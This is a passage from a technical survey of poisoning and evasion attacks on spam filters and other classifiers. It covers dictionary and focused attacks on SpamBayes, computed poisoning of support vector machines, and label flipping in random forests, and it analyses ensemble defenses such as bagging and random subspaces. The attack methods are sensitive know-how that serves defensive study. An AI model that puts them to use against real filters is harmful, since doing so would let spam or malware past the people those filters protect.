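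Against the attacker with full knowledge, bagging made both base classifiers more robust in every setting. Random subspaces slightly helped logistic regression, except when the ensemble had only five members. They never helped the support vector machine, even in the settings where they raised its evenness from 0.233 to as much as 0.251. Biggio and colleagues saw a fairly clear overall link between evenness and robustness, but this exception means that a small rise in evenness does not guarantee protection.

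The results reported for the two weaker attacks used ensembles of ten members, each trained on half the messages (bagging) or half the words (random subspaces). Both methods slightly helped logistic regression. Bagging helped the support vector machine against both attacks, while random subspaces helped it only against the attacker who did not know which words mattered most.

All these gains were small compared with the effect of the attacker's knowledge. With full knowledge, fewer than 20 word changes per message were enough to cut AUC10% to 0.08 for both the single logistic regression filter and its ensembles. The attacker needed more than 60 changes with partial knowledge and more than 400 with a shuffled list. With enough changes, all the spam got past the filters.

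### Why SpamAssassin gave the opposite result

The researchers also used the same two learning methods to set the weights of SpamAssassin's checks. They dropped the checks that no message in the collection triggered, which left 549 features. Nine of these came from SpamAssassin's built-in text classifier and separated spam from good mail far better than the rest.

| Base classifier | Measure | Alone | With bagging | With random subspaces |
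|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | E | 0.200 | 0.190–0.206 | 0.213–0.287 |
| Logistic regression | AUC10% | 0.0984 | 0.0977–0.0983 | 0.0971–0.0983 |
| Support vector machine | E | 0.147 | 0.126–0.162 | 0.177–0.434 |
| Support vector machine | AUC10% | 0.0983 | 0.0983–0.0985 | 0.0952–0.0982 |

Bagging barely changed how even the weights were here, and its ensembles were about as easy to evade as the base classifiers. Random subspaces made the weights more even in every setting and almost always improved robustness to the attacker with full knowledge. The support vector machine gained most and was the only base classifier to show a significant improvement against the weaker attacks.

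Biggio and colleagues attributed the difference to the nine strong checks. A member that sees 30% of the features gets fewer than three of the nine on average, so it has to give more weight to other checks. The final averages then depend less on the nine. In a bagging ensemble, the training messages vary, but every member sees all nine checks and will probably rely on them just as the base classifier does. In the word filters, the base weights were already more even, so leaving out features had less imbalance to correct.

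This explanation fits the effect of subset size. With 20 support vector machines, evenness was 0.434 when each used 30% of the checks but only 0.207 when each used 80%, because a subset that large usually includes most of the nine. However, the explanation came after the fact and rests on one collection of e-mail. The researchers did not, for example, remove the nine checks and repeat the test.

The ensemble with more even weights was also slightly worse at detecting unaltered spam. With an evenness of 0.434, it had an AUC10% of 0.0968, compared with 0.0983 for the single support vector machine, so it missed 3.2% of unaltered spam on average instead of 1.7%. According to the paper's summary of the SpamAssassin results, random subspaces improved accuracy as well as robustness, but its tables show all 18 subspace ensembles slightly below their base classifiers.

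SpamAssassin's developers had already made a similar trade by hand, adjusting the learned weights because they did not trust them to withstand spammers. Their default weights had an evenness of 0.601, far above any of the learned ones, and an AUC10% of 0.0974. Under the worst-case attack, in which the spammer knew the filter well, the default weights were much more robust than either single classifier. Random subspace ensembles matched and sometimes beat them when the attacker made many changes. But the single classifiers did about as well as the default weights against the attacker with partial knowledge, and better against the shuffled attack.

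### Clean training data and altered test messages

In all these spam-filter experiments, Biggio and colleagues trained each filter on the original e-mails and then altered only the spam in the test set. The training set included ordinary, correctly labeled spam, but no messages were added or changed to mislead the filter. The results therefore measure resistance to evasion, not to poisoning.

In their 2009 chapter, Biggio and colleagues took their model of the spammer from earlier work that treated spam filtering as a game in which the attacker can change spam only when the filter is in use. They noted that the model does not directly apply to systems such as intrusion detectors that learn online, where the attacker can also change the training data.

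The tests' measure of success would also miss much of the damage poisoning can do. The simulated spammer never changed a legitimate message, so the attack could lower AUC10% only by making spam look more like legitimate mail. To detect poisoning that makes a filter block legitimate mail, an experiment would have to plant messages in the training set, retrain the filter, and count the legitimate messages it blocks.

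Weight evenness also cannot replace such a test, because poisoning can make the weights more even. Suppose an attacker sends spam full of the word "today", and the weight of that word in the base classifier above rises from 1 to 4. The weights are then 6, 3 and 4, and E rises from 0.5 to about 0.77, almost as high as for the averaged classifier. But the filter is worse, because a legitimate message containing "offer" and "today" now scores 7 instead of 4, which puts it above the threshold of 4.5.

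Random subspaces could still help against poisoning that affects only a few words, since some members of the ensemble may leave those words out. The experiments of 2009 and 2010 don't show whether this works, because none of them trained a random subspace ensemble on poisoned data. The Cagliari group did poison the training data in experiments published in 2011, but the ensemble method it tested was bagging.

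## Bagging tested against poisoned training data, 2011

Before the Cagliari group tested bagging against poisoned training data, Nelson and colleagues had shown that an attacker who controls 1% of SpamBayes's training messages can make the filter useless. They used a dictionary attack, which poisons the filter with messages containing a very large vocabulary, so that it treats ordinary words as signs of spam.

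### How SpamBayes combines its word scores

SpamBayes uses this formula to move the raw score P(w) of each word w towards its preset value:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the preset value, and s controls how much the preset value counts. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, a word that never appears in spam gets a score of 0.25 if it appears in one good message and 0.01 if it appears in 50.

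To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes at most 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool the results of independent statistical tests:

H = 1 − C(−2 × the sum of ln f(w))

S = 1 − C(−2 × the sum of ln(1 − f(w)))

message score = (1 + H − S) / 2

C is the cumulative chi-square distribution, with two degrees of freedom for each word used. H is near 1 when the word scores are high, and S is near 1 when they are low. For a message with two usable words, H simplifies to p × (1 − ln p), where p is the product of their scores. S has the same form, with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w).

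### What 101 messages do to the scores

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 good messages, and the attacker adds 101 messages that each contain a whole dictionary. SpamBayes is trained on them as spam. The table shows what happens to three words that had never appeared in spam, using the same x and s as above.

| Good messages containing the word | Score before the attack | Score after the attack |
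|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.17 |

The attack messages make up only 2% of the spam, but most words appear in far fewer than 2% of good messages. For example, a word that appears in 50 good messages (1% of them) is about twice as common in spam as in good mail after the attack.

A legitimate message whose usable words are the first two in the table scores 0.01 before the attack and 0.92 after it, just above the 0.9 at which SpamBayes labels a message "spam". If the message also contains the third word, its score after the attack is 0.70 and SpamBayes labels it "unsure". Common words therefore give a message some protection, but a larger attack would raise their scores too.

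Nelson and colleagues argued that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word in the attack message. Adding a word does not change the scores of the other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. In what they called a focused attack, an attacker who knows which message to block can include only the words of that message.

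Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, described both as denial-of-service attacks. The Berkeley researchers had classified known attacks on learning systems, then looked for kinds that had received little attention.

### Measured damage to SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues ran the attacks on the TREC 2005 collection, which contains 92,189 e-mails and is based on e-mail from the energy company Enron. For the main dictionary experiment, they trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and averaged the results over ten divisions of the data into training and test messages. They assumed that an attacker can write any message body but cannot choose the headers, so they left the dictionary messages' headers empty.

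The experiments compared three vocabularies. The first was the dictionary of the Aspell spelling checker, with 98,568 words. The second was the 90,000 most common words in a collection of postings from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The third was for a simulated "optimal" attack and included every word the victim might receive.

With 101 attack messages, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Aspell version did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings found in real messages, and the two lists shared only about 61,000 words. The optimal attack quickly made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam. None of the attacks, which were meant to cause false alarms, had much effect on how the filter classified actual spam.

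The 1% figure counts messages, but the attack accounts for a far larger share of the words. When the attacker sent 204 messages, or about 2%, the Usenet version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, so about 86% of the words in the poisoned set came from the attacker. An operator could notice messages of that size, though Nelson and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could use a shorter list of the most frequent words without losing much effect.

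The focused attack needs more messages but can work with partial knowledge of the target e-mail. The researchers picked 20 legitimate e-mails as targets and added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. (The paper gives this as 16% of the training set, but it is 6%.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in each target, SpamBayes changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified 32% of the targets.

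These were laboratory results. In a message to the SpamBayes mailing list titled *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) compared the attack to one in a 2004 technical report and wrote that he had not seen spammers using such attacks.

### The two defenses proposed in 2008

Nelson and colleagues also proposed two defenses, neither of which uses an ensemble. The one they called RONI, for "Reject On Negative Impact", tests each message before the filter learns from it:

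1. Draw 20 messages for training and 50 for testing from the existing pool.
2. Train SpamBayes on the 20 messages and count its mistakes on the 50.
3. Add the message under examination to the 20, retrain, and count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat with new draws until there are five trials, and average the change.
5. Reject the message if it does too much harm.

In the 20-message training set, one attack message makes up nearly 5% of the data, so its effect is easy to see. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages correctly accepted, out of about 25, by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by 4.4. A cutoff between those values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

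Nelson and colleagues called these experiments preliminary, and the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 might narrow with more varied mail. RONI also depends on a fairly clean pool. If 1% of the pool is already dictionary messages, a draw of 20 has about an 18% chance of including at least one, and adding another then does less visible harm. If 10% of the pool is poisoned, the chance is 88%.

RONI did not work against focused attacks. A focused attack message affects a particular future e-mail, so it may do no measurable harm to the 50 messages used for testing.

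The other defense leaves the poison in the training set and moves SpamBayes's thresholds. If a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, spam may still have the higher scores, and different thresholds could separate the two. The defender trains a filter on half the training messages and scores the other half. For each possible threshold t, the defender then calculates:

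g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + good messages scoring above t)

The value g(t) is the share of all errors at threshold t that are missed spam. It is near 0 for a very low threshold and near 1 for a very high one. In one version, the defender sets the boundary between "good" and "unsure" where g is 0.05, and the boundary between "unsure" and "spam" where g is 0.95. The other version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

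With the new thresholds, SpamBayes never labeled legitimate mail as spam at any attack size tested, though it labeled a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it also labeled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attack was only 1% of the training set, so a user would still have to sort most of the spam by hand.

### The case for treating poison as an outlier

At a workshop in Naples in June 2011, Biggio and colleagues from the Cagliari group presented their study of bagging as a defense against poisoning. They expected bagging to reduce the influence of poisoned examples as it does that of other outliers, especially if the most unusual training points were less likely to be sampled.

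It is plausible that poisoned examples would be unusual, because an attacker who controls only a few training examples needs each to have a large effect, and an example that resembles the existing data usually changes little. Dictionary messages are unusual, since no ordinary e-mail contains 90,000 different words, but the watch seller's harmless message could pass for a normal e-mail.

Biggio and colleagues tested bagging on what their abstract calls "a real, widely used spam filter" and on a web-based intrusion detection system. The spam filter was probably SpamBayes, since they cite both the 2008 attack and Robinson's article on the scoring method SpamBayes uses. The other system was probably HMM-Web, a detector of attacks on web applications that Corona, Ariu and Giacinto described in 2009. Two of the three also worked on the 2011 study.

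According to the abstract, "preliminary results" suggest that bagging can be "a very promising defence strategy" against poisoning. The abstract gives no error rates for the base classifier, ordinary bagging or weighted bagging, and no ensemble sizes or amounts of poison. It also does not describe the attacks, so it is unclear whether they were meant to cause false alarms or missed intrusions. Bagging looked useful in early tests on two kinds of detector, but the abstract does not give enough detail to estimate how much protection it gave or how much poison it could withstand.

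Judging by the 2008 numbers, ordinary bagging would probably be a weak defense against a dictionary attack. A full-size replicate of the 10,101 training messages contains 101 attack messages on average, and usually between about 80 and 120. The chance that it contains none is effectively zero. Grandvalet had found that bagging reduces an outlier's influence mainly by leaving it out of some members, but in this attack every member would be trained on attack messages.

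The number of attack messages in each replicate also makes little difference. For the word that appears in 50 good messages, the raw score would be about 0.61 in a member with 80 attack messages and about 0.70 in one with 120, compared with 0.66 in the base classifier. Averaging or voting over such members would give almost the same result as the base classifier.

Drawing the attack messages less often would help more. If each had a tenth of the usual chance of selection, a replicate would contain about ten of them. The raw score of the word in 50 good messages would fall from 0.66 to 0.17, but the score of the word in only 5 good messages would fall from 0.95 to 0.67, so rare words would still look suspicious. The defense then depends on whether the sampling rule can identify the attack messages.

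### How weighted bagging chooses training points

Weighted bagging keeps most of Breiman's procedure but gives apparent outliers a lower chance of selection. The 2011 study by Biggio and colleagues cites a 2010 paper by Segui, Igual and Vitria on weighted bagging for one-class classifiers. The study also lists "Kernel Density Estimator", a standard tool for measuring how crowded the data are around a point, among its keywords.

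A kernel density estimate adds up how close a point is to all the training points, counting near neighbors most and ignoring distant ones. The kernel is the rule that turns a distance into a closeness value. The following example uses a very simple one, and the steps are:

1. Describe each training message by its features. To keep the arithmetic short, use only the number of links, and suppose six messages have 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 links.
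2. Choose a kernel. Let closeness be 3 minus the distance between two messages, or 0 if they are 3 or more apart.
3. For each message, add up its closeness to every message in the set, including itself.
4. Divide each total by the sum of all the totals. The result is the message's chance of selection at each draw.
5. Draw a bootstrap replicate using these chances, train a member on it, and repeat.
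6. Combine the members' outputs as in ordinary bagging.

The message with 4 links has a closeness of 3 to itself, 2 to each of the messages with 3 and 5 links, and 1 to each of those with 2 and 6, for a total of 9. The message with 12 links has no neighbors within reach, so its total is just its closeness to itself, 3.

| Links in the message | Total closeness | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15% |
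| 3 | 8 | 20% |
| 4 | 9 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 8 | 20% |
| 6 | 6 | 15% |
| 12 | 3 | 7.5% |

Under ordinary bagging, each message would have a 16.7% chance of being picked on each draw. With six draws, ordinary bagging leaves the isolated message out of about 33% of replicates, and weighted bagging leaves it out of about 63%. With weighted bagging, most members therefore train without the isolated message and can outvote the others.

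The result depends on seemingly minor details, such as whether a message's closeness to itself counts. If it does not, the isolated message has a total of 0 and never enters a replicate, so the method effectively deletes it. This helps if the attacker sent the message, but hurts if it is a genuine newsletter with an unusual number of links.

### When poisoned points form a cluster

The density estimate gives isolated points a low weight, which an attacker can avoid by sending several similar messages. In this example, the five messages with 2 to 6 links are clean and the attacker adds some of his own. Each replicate in the table has as many draws as there are training messages.

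| Links in the attacker's messages | Attacker's share of the training set | Attacker's share of weighted draws | Replicates with no poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16.7% | 7.5% | 63% |
| 12, 16, 20 | 37.5% | 19.6% | 18% |
| 11, 12, 13 | 37.5% | 33.9% | 4% |
| 12, 12, 12 | 37.5% | 42.2% | 1% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 20.7% | 25% |

When the attacker's three messages are far apart, weighted bagging roughly halves their share of the draws. When they have 11, 12 and 13 links, each one adds to the density around the others, and weighted bagging barely reduces their share. If the three messages are identical, each has a total closeness of 9, as high as that of the most typical clean message. They then make up 37.5% of the training set but 42.2% of the draws, so weighted bagging gives them more influence than ordinary bagging would.

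The last row shows poison that was never isolated. A single message placed in the middle of the clean data has a high density from the start, whatever its label. Estimating density separately for each label would help if the message is labeled "spam" and all its neighbors are good mail, because it would then be isolated among the spam. Separate estimates would not isolate the messages in a cluster of identical spam.

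Changing the kernel doesn't solve the problem either. Cutting its reach from 3 to 1 leaves no clean messages as neighbors of each other, and the three identical messages rise to 64% of the draws. Extending the reach to 12 lowers their share to 34%, only a little below their share of the training set. A very wide kernel makes all the totals similar, so the procedure approaches ordinary bagging.

This weakness matters for the dictionary attack. The attacker's 101 messages can all contain the same words, so a filter that records only which words are present represents them as 101 copies of one point. Legitimate e-mails differ much more from one another. A density estimate based on those features could therefore rate the dictionary messages as highly typical, even though each is far longer than ordinary mail. An estimate that weighted message length heavily might do better, but only if the defender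 also stopped the attack messages from counting as one another's neighbors.

One way to do that is to measure density against a trusted set of messages that the attacker could not have influenced. If the trusted set consists of the five clean messages in the example, a message with 12 links gets a weight of 0 no matter how many copies arrive. But defenders often lack such a set, as Cretu and colleagues noted for network traffic. A trusted set also becomes outdated, and new kinds of legitimate mail would then get low weights too.

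*An Ensemble Generation Method* (2018) described a form of bagging that uses "instance hardness" instead of density to decide which points to distrust. Instance hardness is the likelihood that a classifier of any kind would get a point wrong, and a point's chance of selection is inversely proportional to it. On 19 public data sets, this method was significantly more accurate than ordinary bagging when there was a lot of noise.

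Weighting by hardness could catch some poison that weighting by density misses. A message labeled "spam" in the middle of good mail is hard to classify correctly, so it would get a low weight even though it sits in a dense region. But a cluster of attack messages with the same label, well away from legitimate mail, would be easy to classify and would keep a high weight. The 2018 experiments concerned noisy data, whereas an attacker who knew the weighting rule could choose where to put the poison.

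### Microbagging

Later in 2011, Blaine Nelson and Battista Biggio, who had both worked on attacks and defenses for spam filters, joined Pavel Laskov to propose a more extreme form of bagging in *Microbagging Estimators*. Support vector machines are sensitive to noise in their training data, so the three combined all possible maximal-margin classifiers built on pairs of training points to even out the influence of individual points.

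For one spam message and one good message, the maximal-margin classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, as far from both as possible. In the usual scaling, it gives the spam point a score of +1 and the good point a score of −1. The score of a new point is:

(squared distance to the good point − squared distance to the spam point) / squared distance between the two

A positive score means spam. Averaging this score over all pairs of one spam and one good message produces a single linear classifier without random sampling. Its weights on the training points come directly from the distances between those points, whereas an ordinary support vector machine finds its weights by solving an optimization problem.

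A small example shows how such an average responds to bad data. Two good messages are at 0 and 1 on a line, and two spam messages are at 4 and 5. The four pairs of one good and one spam message have boundaries at 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 3. The combined boundary, where their average score changes sign, is at 2.5. Adding a point at −20 with the label "spam" moves the combined boundary to 3.78, but the classifier still gets all four original messages right. If the bad point is at −2,000, the boundary is at 3.47, so moving the point much farther away gives it no extra influence.

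A bad point close to a good message does much more damage. If the attacker puts a "spam" point at 0.9, it forms a pair with the good message at 1, only 0.1 away. The score of that pair's classifier changes by 2 over this distance, so its slope is 20, compared with 0.4 to 0.67 for the original pairs. This steep slope dominates the average, and the combined classifier gets three of the four original messages wrong.

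Majority voting would avoid this, because each pair would have one vote regardless of its slope. In the example, a vote over the six pairs still classifies all four original messages correctly. But Nelson and colleagues set out to build a linear classifier, and the result would no longer be one. Other ways of scaling the pairs would also change the outcome, so the example shows a risk in the simplest version and does not measure how their method performs.

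Nelson and colleagues compared microbagging with ordinary support vector machines and with robust variants designed to be less sensitive to bad training points. According to the abstract, they used several data sets, but it does not name them or report which method did best. It describes the problem as noise and mentions no attacker, so it gives no evidence that microbagging resists deliberate poisoning. In 2012, the same three researchers studied deliberate attacks in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, where they computed harmful training points for the particular classifier under attack.

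## When the members of an ensemble fail together

An ensemble can correct its base classifier's errors only if enough members classify those inputs correctly. When members fail together, the same poisoned data mislead them on the same inputs, so combining them does not help. Under both bagging and random subspaces, members share much of their training data, and short calculations show how much of the poison they share.

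### How poison spreads over bootstrap replicates

Suppose an attacker controls k of the n training points, and each member trains on a replicate of m draws. Every draw has a k/n chance of picking a poisoned point. The number of poisoned draws therefore has:

mean = m × k/n

standard deviation = √(m × k/n × (1 − k/n))

Dividing the mean by m gives an expected poison fraction of k/n, the same as in the full training set. The replicate size m cancels out, so smaller replicates contain no less poison on average. But they vary more, and more of them contain no poison at all. The chance that all m draws miss the poison is:

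(1 − k/n)^m

If the attacker controls k = 100 of the n = 10,000 training points, 1% of the data is poisoned. A full-size replicate then contains about 100 poisoned points, give or take 10, and the chance that it contains none is about 10^(−44). For most members to be clean, the probability that a sample of m points contains no poison, 0.99^m, must be above one half, so m can be at most 68.

| Poisoned points among 10,000 | Clean full-size replicates | Largest replicate with most members clean |
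|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 6,931 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 692 |
| 100 | practically none | 68 |
| 1,000 | practically none | 6 |

A member can train on some poison and still classify a message correctly. Suppose a learning method misclassifies a certain message as soon as more than 1% of its training sample is poison, so that the base classifier fails once there are 101 poisoned points. About 1% of full-size members fail with 80 poisoned points, and about 97% fail with 120. Their training samples have almost the same poison fraction as the base classifier's, so most of them begin to fail at almost the same number of poisoned points.

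Members trained on 100 draws each would differ more from one another. Under the same 1% rule, 19% of them fail with 80 poisoned points and 34% with 120, and most fail only once the attacker has poisoned about 167 points. This is a modest gain over the base classifier. The calculation assumes that a classifier trained on 100 points tolerates the same share of poison as one trained on 10,000, which may be optimistic.

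### What adding members cannot remove

A larger ensemble does not solve this problem. Suppose that each of M members gives an output with variance s², and that any two members have a correlation of ρ (0 if their outputs vary independently, 1 if they always rise and fall together). The variance of their average combines M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρs²:

variance of the average = (M·s² + M(M − 1)·ρ·s²) / M² = ρ·s² + (1 − ρ)·s² / M

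Only the second term shrinks as M grows. With s² = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the variance is 0.64 for 10 members, 0.604 for 100 and 0.6004 for 1,000. It never falls below 0.6. *Analysis of Intelligent Classifiers and Enhancing the Detection Accuracy* (2015) similarly states that the error rate of an ensemble of decision trees rises with the correlation between trees and falls as the individual trees get better.

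In bagging, the members' errors are correlated because they share a training set. For any given training set, the replicates are independent random draws, so the members' outputs scatter independently around a central value. Adding members averages out this scatter and brings the ensemble closer to that value. If the training set is poisoned, the central value is wrong, and adding members only makes the ensemble's error more consistent.

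The main danger in a deliberate attack is bias rather than variance, because an attacker pushes the members' outputs in one direction. If the poison raises the members' spam scores for a legitimate message by 0.3 on average, the ensemble's expected score rises by the same amount, however many members it has.

### Poisoned features and random subspaces

Members of a random subspace ensemble can avoid poison only by leaving out the features that carry it. Suppose there are 100 features and each member keeps 50 of them. If the attack affects one feature, half the members avoid it. If it affects five, the chance of avoiding all of them is:

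(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) × (46/96) = 2.8%

The table also shows how small the subsets would have to be for most members to avoid the poison completely.

| Poisoned features among 100 | Members with 50 features that avoid them all | Largest subset with most members clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49 |
| 2 | 25% | 29 |
| 5 | 2.8% | 12 |
| 10 | 0.06% | 6 |

Random subspaces also leave the average share of poisoned features unchanged. If five of 100 features are poisoned, a member that keeps 50 has 2.5 of them on average, which is 5% of its features, the same share as in the base classifier. The 2.8% chance that a member draws none of the five understates the protection, because members that draw only one or two may still decide correctly. This protection depends on the attack poisoning only a few features.

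Leaving out features cannot help much against a dictionary attack like the one on SpamBayes, which touches nearly every feature. If 95 of 100 features are poisoned, any member that keeps 50 has at least 45 poisoned ones. Leaving out features cannot help much against wrong labels either. If an attacker relabels a spam message as good mail, each member counts whichever of the message's words it keeps as evidence of good mail.

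### The cost in accuracy

Both tables support using small samples and small subsets, but these make the members less accurate on clean data. A member trained on 68 draws from 10,000 messages learns from less than 1% of them. If one kind of spam makes up 0.5% of the training set, 71% of such members have no example of it in their samples (0.995^68).

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, give figures that show this cost. They compared one random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, with a group of 21 forests that each received a separate part of the training data and then voted. These are the accuracies without any poison:

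| Data | Training examples | One forest on all the data | 21 forests | Examples per forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase e-mails | 2,901 | 94.9% | 90.1% | about 138 |
| Android apps | 11,607 | 98.8% | 97.1% | about 553 |
| Musk molecules | 1,628 | 91.9% | 88.2% | about 78 |

Dividing the data nearly doubled the error rate on the e-mails, from 5.1% to 9.9%. The loss was smallest on the largest data set, as expected, although the three tasks also differ in difficulty. Using small samples would probably reduce accuracy less for an operator with millions of examples than for one with a few thousand.

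Small feature subsets also reduce accuracy on unaltered data. In the SpamAssassin tests of 2010, one ensemble with small subsets missed almost twice as much unaltered spam as the single classifier. In *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) removed the features for duration, bytes exchanged and packet count from three kinds of detector for botnets, which are groups of infected computers under an attacker's control. On ordinary traffic, every performance measure then fell well below what they considered acceptable for an intrusion detector. An ensemble member whose random subset lacked these features would be similarly weak, though better members might outvote it.

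### Poison computed for one classifier, 2012

The dictionary attack needed many messages because it did not use any knowledge of the victim's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed how much more damage an attacker could do by calculating where to put each point. Their method was:

1. Copy an example from one class and give it the label of the other class.
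2. Add it to the training set and retrain the support vector machine.
3. Calculate the direction in which moving this point would most increase the classifier's loss on a separate set of validation examples.
4. Move the point a small step in that direction.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the loss no longer rises noticeably.

The loss for one validation example is max(0, 1 − y × f(x)), where y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the classifier's score. If the correct label is +1, a score of 1.2 adds nothing, a score of 0.4 adds 0.6 and a score of −0.5 adds 1.5. Because the loss rises as a decision becomes less secure, even if the decision is still correct, the attacker can use it to see which small steps are making progress. A count of errors changes in jumps, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow.

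The three researchers tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, in pairs such as 7 and 1. They trained the classifier on 100 images, used 500 for validation, and tested it on about 2,000 of each digit. In the example runs, one computed attack point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started with an ordinary image with the wrong label, which did far less harm than the final version. As the attack progressed, the bottom of a mislabeled 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1. More attack points raised the error further, although the results varied a lot between runs.

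This attacker knew the whole training set and could choose the label of the new point. Biggio and colleagues called the first assumption generally unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker could use similar data instead. They also pointed out that a spammer cannot be sure how users will label a message. The attacker has more control over labels in other systems, such as PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that let its users say whether its decisions were right.

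The researchers attacked single classifiers, so the effect on bagging has to be calculated. If an attacker adds one point to the training set, most full-size replicates would include it. About 60% of half-size replicates would omit it, and the members trained on those could outvote the rest. If the attacker adds five points, only 0.6% of full-size replicates and about 8% of half-size ones would omit them all.

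The attacker's poisoning point may do less harm to an ensemble member than to the base classifier, because the attacker tuned it to the full training set and the member trains on a different sample. The 2012 results don't show how much less.

### Poison that also harms other classifiers, 2017 and 2018

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) extended computed poisoning to neural networks and tested whether poison made for one learning method would harm another. Earlier methods required the attacker to solve the victim's training problem almost exactly at every step of the attack, which took too long for large networks. The new method runs training for a limited number of steps, then works backwards through them to calculate how a slight change to the poisoned point would have changed each one.

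The researchers used two security data sets. Spambase contains 4,601 e-mails, each represented by the presence or absence of 54 words. The other had 530 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and 549 harmless programs. The attacks targeted two linear classifiers (logistic regression and an older method called Adaline) and a small neural network. The researchers trained each classifier on 100 examples plus up to 20 poisoned ones, and averaged the results over ten random divisions of the data.

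When the attacker knew everything about the victim and controlled 15% of the Spambase training data, the linear classifiers' error rose to as much as 30%, and the neural network's to 25%. The results on ransomware were similar, except that the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

The researchers then computed poison against one learning method and tested it on the other two. Poison made for either linear classifier did almost as much harm to the other, and less but still noticeable harm to the neural network. Poison made for the network had a much weaker effect on the linear classifiers. In a smaller test on images of digits, poison made for logistic regression had no effect on a larger neural network, and poison made for that network harmed logistic regression no more than random label errors would.

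If poison designed against one learning method can harm another, it seems likely to harm ensemble members that use the same method on overlapping data. Bagging trains the same kind of classifier on every replicate, and two full-size replicates share about 40% of the original training points (0.63 × 0.63). Two random subspace members share every row and, if each keeps half the features, a quarter of the features on average. The evidence is indirect, however, because Muñoz-González and colleagues tested different learning methods on the same training data, whereas bagging trains one method on different samples.

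*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives an approximate formula for when such poison works. The attacker computes a change to a poisoned point using a substitute classifier. The loss of the actual target is then roughly:

loss before the change + (change to the point) · (gradient of the target's loss)

The gradient is the direction in which moving the point would harm the target most. The dot stands for a product that depends on the angle between the two directions. The attack has its full effect when the directions are the same, 87% of it at 30 degrees, half at 60 degrees, and none at 90 degrees. Members therefore resist the same poison together only if the angle between their gradients is large.

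The formula treats the loss as linear, so it is reliable only for small changes. But it suggests that an ensemble of linear classifiers and neural networks would be harder to poison with a single set of points than an ensemble of one kind. It also shows how an attacker could target an averaging ensemble directly, by calculating the gradient for each member and following the average. Attacking 50 members would take about 50 times as much computation as attacking one. The 2017 method does not work directly on decision trees because it needs a learner that adjusts its parameters gradually. The attacker would have to compute the poison on another classifier and hope it also harmed the trees.

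### Random forests with flipped labels

A random forest combines bagging with random feature selection. Each decision tree trains on a bootstrap replicate and chooses each split from a few features drawn at random, and the trees then vote. Because security products often use forests, researchers have run more poisoning tests on them than on plain bagging or random subspaces.

Drawing a new subset of features at each split isolates trees from a poisoned feature less well than Ho's method, which fixes one subset for the whole tree. If a tree has 50 splits and considers 10 of 100 features at each, the chance that it never considers a particular poisoned feature is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Under Ho's method, the chance is 50% for a tree given half the features.

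Anisetti and colleagues flipped randomly chosen training labels in their e-mail and Android data, so that some spam was labeled as good mail, some malware as harmless apps, and the reverse. They repeated each test five times. The table gives the average accuracy of an ordinary random forest on clean test data.

| Labels flipped | Spambase | Android malware |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 96.5% |
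| 20% | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| 30% | 84.1% | 82.8% |
| 35% | 77.5% | 76.3% |

Performance fell faster as more labels were flipped. Flipping the first 10% lowered it by 3.2 percentage points on Spambase and 2.3 on the Android data, but going from 30% to 35% lowered it by about 6.5 points on each. This pattern would be expected if the trees fail together. At 35%, a full-size replicate of the 2,901 Spambase messages would contain 35% wrong labels, give or take less than one percentage point, so hardly any tree would have a much cleaner sample than the others. But a single classifier could decline in the same way, and the researchers did not test a single tree for comparison.

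The simulated attacker knew nothing about the forest and picked the labels to flip at random, so this poisoning did not target the ensemble. Someone who could flip 10% of the labels would do better to concentrate on one kind of malware, where wrong labels could outnumber correct ones. Anisetti and colleagues also altered the features of some training examples, for instance by setting values to zero, and found no substantial loss of accuracy.

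Later test results conflict on how robust forests are. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reported that a forest's accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were wrong. The forest started out as the most accurate of the classic models but was less robust than a support vector machine. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found the opposite ranking. With 20% of the labels flipped, the forest lost 0.75 percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits and 0.2 on pictures of clothing. Two linear classifiers, one of them a support vector machine, lost clearly more.

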